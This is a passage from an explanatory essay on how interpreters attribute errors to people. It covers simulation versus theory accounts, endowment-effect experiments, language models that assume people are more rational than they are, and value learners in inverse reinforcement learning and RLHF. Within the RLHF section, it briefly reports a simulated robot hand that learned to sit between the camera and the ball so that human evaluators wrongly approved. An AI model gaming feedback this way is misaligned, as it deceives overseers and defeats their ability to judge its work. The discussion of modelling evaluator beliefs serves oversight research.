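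Fodor and Lepore think we can predict errors without first assuming that people are rational. We can confidently predict that a stranger will see the moon as larger near the horizon, even though psychologists don't know whether unconscious reasoning causes the illusion. We can also predict that a certain chess player will fall for every knight fork (a move in which a knight attacks two pieces at once) without knowing what is wrong with his planning. We need only a reliable connection between one state of mind and another, or between a state of mind and an action. Fodor and Lepore suggest that talk of belief would be useful for prediction even if people who believed "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" went on to believe "*q*" only 87% of the time.

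Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, asks how anyone could establish such a figure. He imagines a 999-page questionnaire of sentences to mark true or false, on which people mark "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" true and "*q*" false in 13% of the relevant cases. We would still have to decide whether they believed the first two sentences and failed to draw the conclusion, or misunderstood one of them. Dennett says the best possible evidence that we were wrong to attribute the first two beliefs is evidence that the person believes "not *q*". Looking inside people's heads for written sentences wouldn't help, because we would have to translate those too. He attributes the moon illusion and the knight forks, like other lapses, to how people are built, and holds that we have to presuppose rationality to describe the abilities that fail in these cases.

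Dennett is right that no single answer on the questionnaire proves an error, but an interpreter can also consider what the person says and does elsewhere. Suppose a woman marks "Today is Tuesday" and "If it is Tuesday, the museum is closed" as true, marks "The museum is closed today" as false, and sets off for the museum. That morning she put her bins out, as she does every Tuesday, and last week she warned a tourist not to go to the museum on a Tuesday. She plainly understood both sentences and failed to infer from them that the museum was closed.

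Each of these further observations needs interpreting too. To learn anything from the bins, we have to assume that she connected the day with the collection in the usual way. So we can identify an error in one part of a person's thinking only by assuming that other parts are sound, or at least work as we expect. We can question those parts later, but not all of them at once. This limits the empirical reading, because interpreters have to start by assuming that other people are like them and can only correct that assumption piece by piece.

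Toadvine reports that Henderson answers the worry that such a theory would confirm itself by saying that interpreters who work this way still meet behaviour they can't explain. Their expectations therefore don't determine everything they find. They could still miss some of their mistakes, though, because a wrong interpretation that happened to predict well would leave no behaviour unexplained.

With other species, the interpreter has fewer earlier interpretations to rely on and less reason to expect likeness, but she may still be able to say something definite. Dennett discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Ruth Millikan about what the signal from a frog's eye to its brain means. Perhaps no English sentence means the same as the signal, but we could still construct English sentences whose truth would guarantee that the signal is correct. "There is a fly just to the frog's left" might be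 one, although no frog has our concept of a fly.

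## How can an interpreter know which errors to expect?

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity attributes to people the mistakes she expects them to make, so she will misunderstand them if she expects the wrong ones. Because the statistician had never felt tempted by the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem, he couldn't work out from his own reactions why the contestant stayed with her door. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people work out why others make the mistakes they do.

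### Two accounts of how we predict people

On the simulation account, we use our own minds as models of other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the idea has roots in what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy, and its modern form dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper defending it. Alvin Goldman took it up in *Interpretation psychologized* (1989). He thought philosophers of interpretation had neglected psychology, and that their accounts couldn't help us if they conflicted with how people actually interpret one another. Jackman notes that Goldman judged the principle of charity by this standard and found it implausible, since we often attribute false or inconsistent beliefs to people.

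Like Grandy, simulation theorists think we predict people by supposing that we had their beliefs and desires. They add that we do this by feeding these pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making while it is "off-line", meaning that it doesn't control what we do. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues explain how this might work for inferences too. Suppose Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and he learns that Maria is Italian. We run both beliefs through our own reasoning and get the conclusion that Maria likes pasta. We don't start believing it ourselves, but we expect Sven to.

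If this is how we predict people, we can foresee an error without knowing that it is one. Suppose a woman who commits the gambler's fallacy herself, but has never heard of it, wants to predict a roulette player's next bet. She imagines having just watched six reds, feels that black is due, and predicts a bet on black.

According to the theory account, we predict what people will do from beliefs about how they think, much as we predict where a ball will land from beliefs about how objects move. We may not be able to state these beliefs. A woman who uses a theory will predict the bet on black only if she believes, at some level, that gamblers expect a run to end.

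These accounts describe how people predict one another, whereas the two readings of humanity concern what an interpreter should attribute. But they bear on that question, because if our own minds reliably reproduced other people's errors, an interpreter could satisfy the empirical reading by projecting herself, and it would rarely matter which reading she followed.

Dennett objected in *Making Sense of Ourselves* that simulation needs a theory to guide it. In his example, retold in the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks herself what she will do when the wind blows. Her answer depends on how much she knows about the physics of bridges. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different.

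Goldman replied that a simulation doesn't need a theory if the person running it can go through the same process herself. A person can't respond to the wind as a bridge does, but she can make a decision as another person does, because she makes decisions all the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means we don't need to know how other people's minds work, because we can carry out the process for them.

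The reply works for the step from beliefs and desires to a decision, as long as the two people make decisions in the same way. It doesn't help us choose what to pretend, which was Quine's worry about imagining Caesar in a modern war.

### The price of a lottery ticket

Mistaken predictions can help us decide whether people interpret others by simulating them or by using a theory. Nichols and colleagues point out that someone who simulates can go wrong because her decision-making differs from the other person's, or because she gives it the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. Someone who uses a theory can also go wrong, because the theory leaves something out. Nichols and colleagues therefore looked for a quirk of behaviour that people share but don't know about, since people who simulate should predict it anyway.

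They chose one that the psychologist Ellen Langer had reported in 1975. Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool at an insurance office. She let some people choose their ticket and gave others no choice. Later she asked how much they would want to sell their ticket back. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although choosing a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win.

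Stich and Shaun Nichols had already described this experiment to some students, who expected no significant difference between the groups. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris thought the test unfair because Langer's subjects had each experienced one condition and then waited several days, while the students heard about both within a minute or two. The students might well have pretended the wrong things as a result. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and designed a better test.

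In the first part, 30 people judged whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket in a $30 lottery as a reward. Half picked their ticket from three, and half took the one the experimenter handed them. About five minutes later, the experimenter said he might want to buy some tickets back. Those who had picked their ticket asked for $6.29 on average, and the others asked for $1.60.

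In the second part, the experimenters filmed a man who was secretly working with them going through the same procedure. They made one film in which he picked his ticket and one in which he was given it, and showed each to a different group. The 38 people who saw him pick predicted that he would ask for $7.82 on average, while the 39 who saw him take what he was given predicted $9.37. A few very high predictions inflated both averages. Without those above $15, the averages fell to $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The same observers did well at predicting his answers about grammar, getting 84% right.

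Nichols and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if people simulate. The observers came from the same population as the people in the first part, so they probably made decisions the same way, and they had watched everything that happened. The easy explanation on the theory account is that our everyday theory of people doesn't include this quirk.

The experiment is also a problem for Stich's earlier view that we can comfortably attribute an error only if we can imagine making it. The observers would probably have asked for more if they had chosen a ticket, but they didn't imagine that anyone would. So people may be unable to imagine errors they do make.

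But the evidence is weaker than it looks. With the absurd answers removed, the observers predicted a difference of $1.15, about a quarter of the real one, so they may have foreseen a little of the effect. Anton Kühberger and his colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect and failed. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that Kühberger's subjects were presumably Austrian, while theirs and Langer's were American. They added that people who simulate should predict whatever happened in the experiment they watched, even if it wouldn't happen elsewhere. This second reply fails if the difference between two groups of 15 was a fluke, because then nobody could have foreseen it by any method, and the observers who predicted no difference were right about people in general.

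### Owners and buyers

The endowment effect provides better evidence. People value a thing more once they own it, probably because losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. In an experiment that Nichols and colleagues describe, George Loewenstein and a colleague showed a university class a mug and asked about half the students to imagine owning it and say how much money they would trade it for. Then they gave everyone a mug and made real offers. In one group, students who had predicted they would want $3.73 on average now wanted $5.40. They had mispredicted their own behaviour only minutes ahead, so differences between people's minds can't explain the mistake.

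In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) tested whether people can predict the effect in others. They gave mugs to 31 students and asked each for the lowest price they would accept. They asked another 30 students for the highest price they would pay for a mug. Each student then guessed the other group's average price.

| | Own price | Guess about the other side | Other side's real price |
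|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $5.40 | $2.93 | $1.56 |
| Buyers | $1.56 | $4.06 | $5.40 |

Both groups knew that owners would want more than buyers would pay. The real gap was $3.84, and each group expected about $2.50, roughly two thirds of it. When the experimenters repeated the study with 43 other students, they offered half of them $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, but the reward made no significant difference.

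Owning a mug may not fully explain the owners' mistake. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, found that people generally overestimate how much others will pay for things. That could explain why owners guessed too high about buyers, but not why buyers guessed too low about owners.

These mistakes cost people money. In a third study, 26 students acted as agents for an imaginary buyer who had given them $10 to buy a mug. Each could make one offer to an owner and keep the change if the owner accepted. The agents offered $4.92 on average, while the owners wanted at least $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. An agent who knew the owners' prices would have offered $6.50 and earned about $2.15 on average, compared with the 75 cents the real agents earned.

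One agent was so angry when her offer failed that she shouted insults at the owners and accused them of cheating her. In the next study, Van Boven and colleagues asked people whose deals had failed to rate explanations of the other side's behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated greed 5.34 and the endowment effect 4.17. An interpreter who doesn't expect a common quirk may blame a bad motive instead, which is neither charitable nor humane.

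In the first study, one of the two classes had read about the endowment effect and attended a lecture on it, which described a mug experiment almost identical to the one they were about to take part in. Their guesses were too close to their own prices by $1.54 on average, compared with $1.17 in the other class, and the difference wasn't significant. This is a problem for the theory account, because if we predict people by consulting our beliefs about them, students who had just learned the relevant fact should have done better. But Van Boven and colleagues didn't check how much the students had taken in.

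Owning a mug did help. In the last study, all 54 students were agents, but 29 of them first received a mug. These students offered $6.24 on average for someone else's mug, and the others offered $5.36. The students with mugs also thought they would ask for more if they were selling ($5.91 versus $5.06). Their direct guesses about the owner's price were higher by a smaller amount ($5.35 versus $4.90), and that difference could have been chance.

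This pattern suggests that people do start from themselves. In *Changing Places*, Dunning, Nordgren and colleagues (2013) propose that we predict another person's reaction by first predicting how we would react in that person's situation, then adjusting for how we think the person differs from us. They argue that the first step can produce serious errors. A student without a mug knows that owners have mugs but fails to imagine their reluctance to part with them. Simulation theorists could describe this as a wrong input, but that admission would damage their case, because owning a mug you have just examined is one of the easiest things to pretend.

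### The argument from error

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) bases a more general argument on the direction of people's mistakes. In one example, an inner tube slides down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. Someone who predicted where it would land by sending a tiny tube down a model slide might read the model carelessly, but the errors would scatter evenly around the right answer. But many people think the tube will keep curving after it leaves the slide, and almost nobody thinks it will curve the other way. Errors in one direction suggest that people are applying a false theory of motion.

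Saxe finds similar patterns in what people expect of one another. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both saw that a bead from the round dish went into a bag, but its colour was hidden, and only the child knew that it was green. When Ruffman asked what colour the adult thought it was, the children overwhelmingly said red. They should have said that the adult didn't know if they had put themselves in the adult's place, or green if they had failed to set aside what they knew. Saxe thinks they were applying a crude rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

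Adults sometimes expect too few errors from other people and sometimes too many. Famous experiments on obedience, conformity and judgement surprise us because we expect people to be more reasonable than they are. But Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found the opposite in married couples. They asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events, and then how they expected their spouses to answer. People took as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, yet they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected even more of this bias.

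The couples' errors are particularly hard to explain by simulation. A husband would have been right if he had assumed that his wife would answer as he just had. He went wrong because he applied the popular belief that people flatter themselves.

Simulation theorists usually reply that people simulate with the wrong inputs. Saxe accepts this for one kind of mistake, in which we forget that others don't know what we know. For other mistakes, she says, they have to explain why the inputs are wrong in just these ways. If they answer that our beliefs about people determine what we pretend, they are relying on a theory again. Saxe prefers a mixed account, in which we use a theory to set up and constrain a simulation.

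*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* replies to Saxe's examples, including the over-generous and over-cynical expectations, and argues that simulation can explain why the errors are systematic. Nichols and Stich, who had first used errors against simulation, partly changed their minds in 2003. They observed that people are bad at predicting biased decisions but good at predicting many ordinary inferences, such as Sven's, and concluded that we should presume accurate predictions come from simulation and inaccurate ones don't. Saxe disagrees, because a theory full of shortcuts will usually give the right answer too.

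By then the two sides were already closer. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) argued that people had used "simulation" for so many different processes that it was no longer useful to ask which account had won.

For the principle of humanity, which errors people foresee matters more than how they foresee them. People predict others' ordinary inferences well, but they underestimate how much owning a mug makes someone value it, and they overestimate how selfish spouses will be. So an interpreter who wants to attribute the errors people really make can't rely on her imagination or her everyday beliefs about human nature.

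### Language models as interpreters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which might teach them what mistakes people make. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.

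They first asked the models to predict choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Their standard of rational choice was to always take the gamble with the higher average payoff.

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the actual choices. When the other models reasoned first, their predictions also followed the rule more closely than people's choices did, though only slightly for the smallest model. Without the reasoning, the models' predictions matched neither people's choices nor the rule well, and GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed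 not to depend on the probabilities at all.

The form of the question could explain part of the result. If 60% of people would take a gamble, the best guess about any one person is that he will take it, so a model that always makes the best guess will look more consistent than people are. But Liu and colleagues also asked what share of people would choose each gamble, and the answers followed the rule only slightly less closely.

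The models may have been projecting their own choices onto people. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule, so it predicted that people would choose much as it did. But when they asked it what monkeys would choose, it predicted less rational choices, and these matched people's actual choices better than its predictions about people did.

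The second task was instead to infer preferences from choices. It came from an experiment by Alan Jern and his colleagues, in which people saw 47 choices between sets of sweets. In every case the chooser had taken a set that included a particular sweet, X. People ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested a liking for X. For example, choosing X alone over two other sweets suggests a stronger liking than taking X when nothing else was available. In a second version, electric shocks replaced the sweets.

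People's rankings of the choices between sweets correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes people choose rationally apart from some random error. GPT-4o's rankings, after step-by-step reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's. With the shocks, people's rankings matched the rational model's a little less closely, and GPT-4o's were closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational model's (0.74 at best). Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share our expectation that other people will act rationally, and that this may be why these models seem so human to us.

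The task with the sweets can't show that ordinary interpreters are more charitable than humane, because people have little reason to make a mistake when choosing between sweets. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity should therefore also assume that the chooser took what he liked. To separate the two principles, we need cases in which people commonly make mistakes.

The gambles are such a case, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of what people would predict about them. They cite an earlier study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which found that people correctly predict whether others will lean towards avoiding a risk or taking it, but expect others to lean less strongly than they do themselves. The owners and buyers likewise expected a real effect but underestimated its size. An interpreter who followed strict charity wouldn't have expected these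 departures at all, so people seem closer to following humanity with poor expectations. The spouses, who expected a bias that wasn't there, were less charitable than they should have been.

Companies have since released far more capable models than the ones Liu and colleagues tested. Bini and Jin (2026) report that larger or more advanced models answer more like people in tasks about preferences, but that large, advanced models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If a newer model predicts people by projecting its own responses, it may therefore do better with choices between gambles but still miss an error of belief such as the gambler's fallacy. Priyadarshini's *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* describes a study in which this overestimate led models to misjudge people in strategic situations. Neither result shows whether the newest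 models would still make the mistake about gambles that Liu and colleagues found.

### Imagining and finding out

The evidence favours the empirical reading of humanity, and the fourth mug study shows why. Before making their offers, about half of the agents imagined that they owned the mug and said how much they would ask for it. They said $5.45 on average, while the real owners wanted $7.38. If an agent should attribute to an owner the price she imagines she would ask in the owner's place, she should attribute a price that is almost $2 too low. Imagining ownership didn't improve the agents' offers, either. Those who had done it offered $6.00 on average, and the others offered $6.40.

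A defender of self-projection could say that the agent should attribute to owners what she *would* want if she owned a mug, not what she imagines she would want. This version gives a much better answer, because she would probably value a mug she received as other owners do. But she can't learn that price by imagining it, so she has to own a mug or find out what owners ask. An agent who knew the owners' prices in that study could have offered $8, and three quarters of them would have accepted.

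Language models can also learn from a record of what people do. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained one on people's choices between gambles, and it then predicted such choices about as well as statistical models built for the purpose.

For most mistakes, an interpreter has no such record, and her general opinions about people may make her guesses less accurate, as they did for the husbands and wives. Her own past behavior is often better evidence than those opinions or her imagination. Someone buying a used car may think the seller is greedy until she remembers how much she wanted for her own car.

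## How do value learners build human error into their inferences?

A value learner is a program that infers what a person wants from behaviour or feedback. For example, a shopping site uses customers' purchases to work out what they might want next, and companies train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. The designers of a value learner have to give it an error model, which describes how people's choices depart from what would best serve their goals. They have to write this model as formulas, whereas people interpreting each other can leave their expectations about error vague.

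### From behaviour to goals

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. This works well if the programmers can specify the reward. In chess they can give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and programs that learned this way by playing against themselves now beat every human player. But it is hard to choose rewards that would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, two examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from Paul Christiano and his colleagues.

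Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, observes what someone does and looks for the reward function, a numerical statement of goals, that best explains it. Simply copying the person wouldn't require designers to assume that people choose well, but a copy is of little use in a situation the person never faced. A program that has inferred that a cyclist dislikes hills enough to ride an extra mile to avoid one can plan a route for her in a city she has never visited. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of the app's recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

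Behaviour never settles the reward function by itself. If every outcome had a reward of zero, for example, any action at all would be as good as any other, so that reward function is consistent with whatever a person does. The person's beliefs matter as well, as they did for the woman with the umbrella. Many value learners therefore consider a range of hypotheses about the person, each of which specifies goals, beliefs and biases, and compare them using Bayes' rule:

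P(goals, beliefs, biases | actions) ∝ P(actions | goals, beliefs, biases) × P(goals, beliefs, biases)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the program observes any actions. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability of the actions if the hypothesis is true. We made the same calculation for the roulette player.

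Value learners build human error into the likelihood, the rule that gives the probability of each action, including mistaken ones, for a given set of goals and beliefs. The program needs this rule because it can't predict what someone will do from their goals and beliefs alone. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that every method of learning rewards from people contains some model of how they produce the data. Designers who never think about human error therefore still include an error model, usually one that assumes people make no mistakes.

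### Perfect choice and random error

The simplest rule is that people always take the best action available. The value of an action, *Q*, is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Under this rule, called perfect optimality, the action with the highest *Q* has a probability of 1 and every worse action has a probability of 0.

This rule fails if the person makes a single mistake. Suppose a man who prefers tea presses the coffee button on a drinks machine by accident. The program has to assign zero probability to his preferring tea, and no later evidence can raise it. If he also chooses tea a hundred times, that rules out his preferring coffee, which leaves only the hypothesis that he doesn't care which he drinks.

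The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann because a formula of his for the energies of particles has the same form. People choose each action *a* with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

P(*a*) = exp(β*Q*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(β*Q*(*b*)) over every available action *b*

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he gets closer to always picking the best one. If β is 1 and there are two options, he picks the worse one 27% of the time when it is worse by 1, but only about 2% when it is worse by 4. The program can now treat one cup of coffee among a hundred cups of tea as a slip. Researchers still use this rule widely. For instance, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to people's demonstrations of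 a task.

Economists arrived at nearly the same formula from a different assumption. According to Rawat and Rust, they assume that people always choose what is best for them but know things about their situation that the observer doesn't, so their choices only look random. On that view, the man pressed the coffee button because he had slept badly. The formula is consistent with both explanations, so a program's success with it doesn't show that people make random errors.

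Boltzmann rationality can't represent a systematic mistake, however. As long as β is above zero, it assumes that a person chooses the better of two options more than half the time. If someone usually chooses the worse one, the program will infer that he prefers it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

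More data makes the problem worse, because random errors tend to cancel out over many observations while errors in one direction add up. Suppose a woman buys a doughnut on 15 of 20 lunch breaks and a healthy meal on the other five, and the program has to infer which she values more. If the difference in value is 1 and β is 1, each doughnut multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by *e*, or about 2.7, and each meal divides them by the same amount. After 20 lunches, the odds are *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of doughnuts. If the designers set β to 0.1 because they think people are unreliable, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1, still in favour of doughnuts, but they return to about 22,000 to 1 after 200 lunches in the same proportions.

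### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues were early to describe the alternative, which is to include systematic errors in the model of the person and infer them together with the person's preferences. They focused on false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

Discounting means giving less weight to things that come later. When people discount hyperbolically, the weight falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

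Suppose the woman values a doughnut at 6 and a healthy meal at 10, and divides each value by one plus the delay in minutes. As she leaves her office, the doughnut shop is six minutes away, and the café that serves the meal is three minutes past it.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Meal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 6 ÷ (1 + 6) = 0.86 | 10 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1.00 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 ÷ (1 + 0) = 6 | 10 ÷ (1 + 3) = 2.5 |

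She sets out for the meal but buys a doughnut instead. She changes her mind when the shop is three and a half minutes away, at which point both options are worth 1.33 to her. If the values fell by the same percentage with every minute of delay, she wouldn't change her mind, because whichever option was better when she left the office would still be better at the shop.

A program that assumes she chooses optimally, without discounting, will infer from the purchase that she values a doughnut more than the meal. Adding random error helps very little. If β is 1, the true values of 6 for the doughnut and 10 for the meal imply less than a 2% chance that she would buy the doughnut, so the program will treat the purchase as strong evidence against those values.

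A program that models how she discounts will calculate a 97% chance of the purchase from the same values. It will infer only that she probably doesn't value the meal at more than four times as much as the doughnut, since otherwise she would have walked on. If it is also told that she set out for the meal, it can infer that she probably values the meal at more than 10/7 times as much as the doughnut. If the doughnut's value is 6, the meal's value is probably between about 8.6 and 24.

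In practice, the program would have to infer whether she discounts. The purchase alone fits both giving in to temptation and preferring doughnuts. A lunch service could distinguish the two by asking her to order before she leaves the office. If she has been giving in to temptation, she will order the meal.

The designers have to judge whether discounting is an error, because the formulas don't settle it. Someone could describe the same woman as caring a great deal about the next few minutes, and then the doughnut would be just what she wanted. Evans and colleagues instead treat the undiscounted values as her preferences, which puts what she wanted when she left the office ahead of what she wanted at the shop. Most people would probably agree with them about doughnuts.

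### Alice and Beth

The behavior of a person who discounts also depends on how well she can foresee her own choices. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who expects to keep ranking her options as she does now, from a sophisticated planner, who knows that she will find the doughnut harder to resist when she is standing next to it and plans for this.

They placed both in a gridworld, a simplified map on which a simulated person moves from square to square. The map had a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store, one slightly closer to the starting point than the other. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to the café, which leads her past the further doughnut store, and she goes in. Her route makes no sense if she chooses optimally, because she would have gone to the nearer store if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and would have kept going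 if she had wanted the café.

Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees what would happen on Alice's route and takes a longer one that avoids the store. If there were no longer route, she would either go straight to the nearer doughnut store or, if she valued the café enough, walk past the other doughnut store to the café, knowing that she could resist.

The program has to infer five things about a person from these routes: her beliefs about the restaurants, the value she gives to each, whether she discounts (and if so, which kind of planner she is), how steeply she discounts, and how random her choices are. Before taking a route into account, it treats every setting within a fixed range as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the route would be under each combination of settings.

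If the program assumes that Alice knows which restaurants are open, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

Beth's route becomes more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and the program has no information about whether she knew. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have walked to the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The program keeps both explanations. It attributes a strong liking for noodles to her only on the hypotheses where she thought the shop was open, because otherwise her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

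In the last example, the same person makes three trips, buying doughnuts on two of them and taking Beth's detour to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, which is not much better than a coin toss. Still, it didn't infer that she preferred doughnuts just because she bought them more often. A version without discounting did infer that, and could explain the detour only as a random error. The program becomes more confident that she prefers the café if it starts with a lower probability of very erratic behaviour.

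### Do people interpret Alice the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges, because Alice was fictional and they could not check her preferences. They reasoned that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the traveler had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two trips suggesting that she liked the café best. When they rated several explanations from 1 to 3, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of a wish for variety or a simple preference.

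In the second, people saw no earlier trips and didn't know how much she knew. Thirty-one of them explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. Some thought Alice hadn't realised there was a closer doughnut store, and others thought she liked the second store better. For each route, the program and the judges agreed on the three best explanations. The program ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, because temptation explains a route like Alice's only if the values of the café and the doughnut fall within a narrow range.

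In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 27 of them (54%) thought she preferred the café. This is close to the program's 0.59, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the judges were almost evenly divided. The result does count against the idea that people simply assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often, since almost everyone would then have said doughnuts.

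All three experiments test whether the program interprets people as other people do, not whether it interprets them correctly. Students without a mug badly underestimated what an owner would ask for one, so a program that agreed with them would also have been wrong. Evans and colleagues named two priorities for further work, which were finding a better standard than human judgement and trying more realistic situations.

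### What did the evaluator think she saw?

Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to train chatbots. People say which of two outputs they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to predict their answers by giving each output a score. The chatbot then learns to produce outputs with high scores. The standard formula for predicting people's choices is Boltzmann rationality with two options.

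The people who give this feedback may be wrong about what they are judging. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. The program learned to put the hand there.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to attach feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know that she thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval tells us that she wants it to hold the ball. They describe each piece of behaviour by its features, and distinguish how strongly a feature is present from how strongly the evaluator thinks it is:

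- rating = the sum, over all features, of (believed strength × how much she likes the feature)
- true value = the sum, over all features, of (actual strength × how much she likes the feature)

The program uses the ratings to work out how much she likes each feature, and then applies those likings to what really happened.

One of their examples is a reviewer who misses a security flaw in code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −3. He rates a sound program 1, and gives the same rating to one with a flaw he hasn't noticed. A value learner that assumes he saw everything will infer that he doesn't mind flaws. One that models his beliefs will infer nothing about how he values flaws, because he thought neither program had any. Under that model, even a reward function that favours security flaws would fit his ratings.

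Now he reviews a third program whose flaw is obvious, and rates it −2. The learner that models his beliefs can infer that he values a flaw at −3. It can then assign −2 to the program whose flaw he missed, although he rated it 1. The learner that assumes he saw everything has two flawed programs with different ratings, and can only attribute the difference to chance.

Lang and Forré prove that feedback from a mistaken evaluator is enough to recover what she values if the features she thinks she sees across all the examples can be combined to give the features of anything the AI might do. For this condition to hold, she must at least sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters.

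The result assumes that the program has an accurate description of what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest approximating those beliefs with a large AI model, either by instructing it to interpret the behaviour as a typical human evaluator would or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this idea speculative and did not test it. The language models that Liu and colleagues studied predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, which is a reason to check any such model's account of an evaluator's beliefs against real evaluators.

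Evaluators can also be wrong about what an AI system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine someone comparing two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short cliff road and one on a longer inland road. She should prefer the cliff road if she thinks the car drives perfectly, and the inland road if she thinks it might swerve. A program that ignores her beliefs could mistake her doubts about the car for a dislike of short journeys.

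To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed one group of people a video of a car driving well and another group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared clips of legal driving, some faster and some more cautious. In the final sample of 46 people per group, those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

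In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues also varied how often a program moved at random near a cliff, and how often the simulated evaluator thought it did. When the program never moved at random, it earned 7.92 on average if the evaluator knew this, and 3.47 if she thought half its moves were random. The program usually did best when the evaluator's beliefs were accurate, but when a tenth of its moves were random, it did better with an evaluator who thought none were.

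They recommend correcting the evaluators' beliefs by showing them a representative sample of what the system currently does. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach when several people take turns teaching one learner. A returning teacher may not know what the others have taught the learner, so it shows her an example of what it has learned so far. Where this works, designers have less need to model people's false beliefs.

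### Ignoring a biased answer

Evaluators with accurate information can still reason badly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Boltzmann formula but give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias explains the evaluator's choice, and the program sets

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

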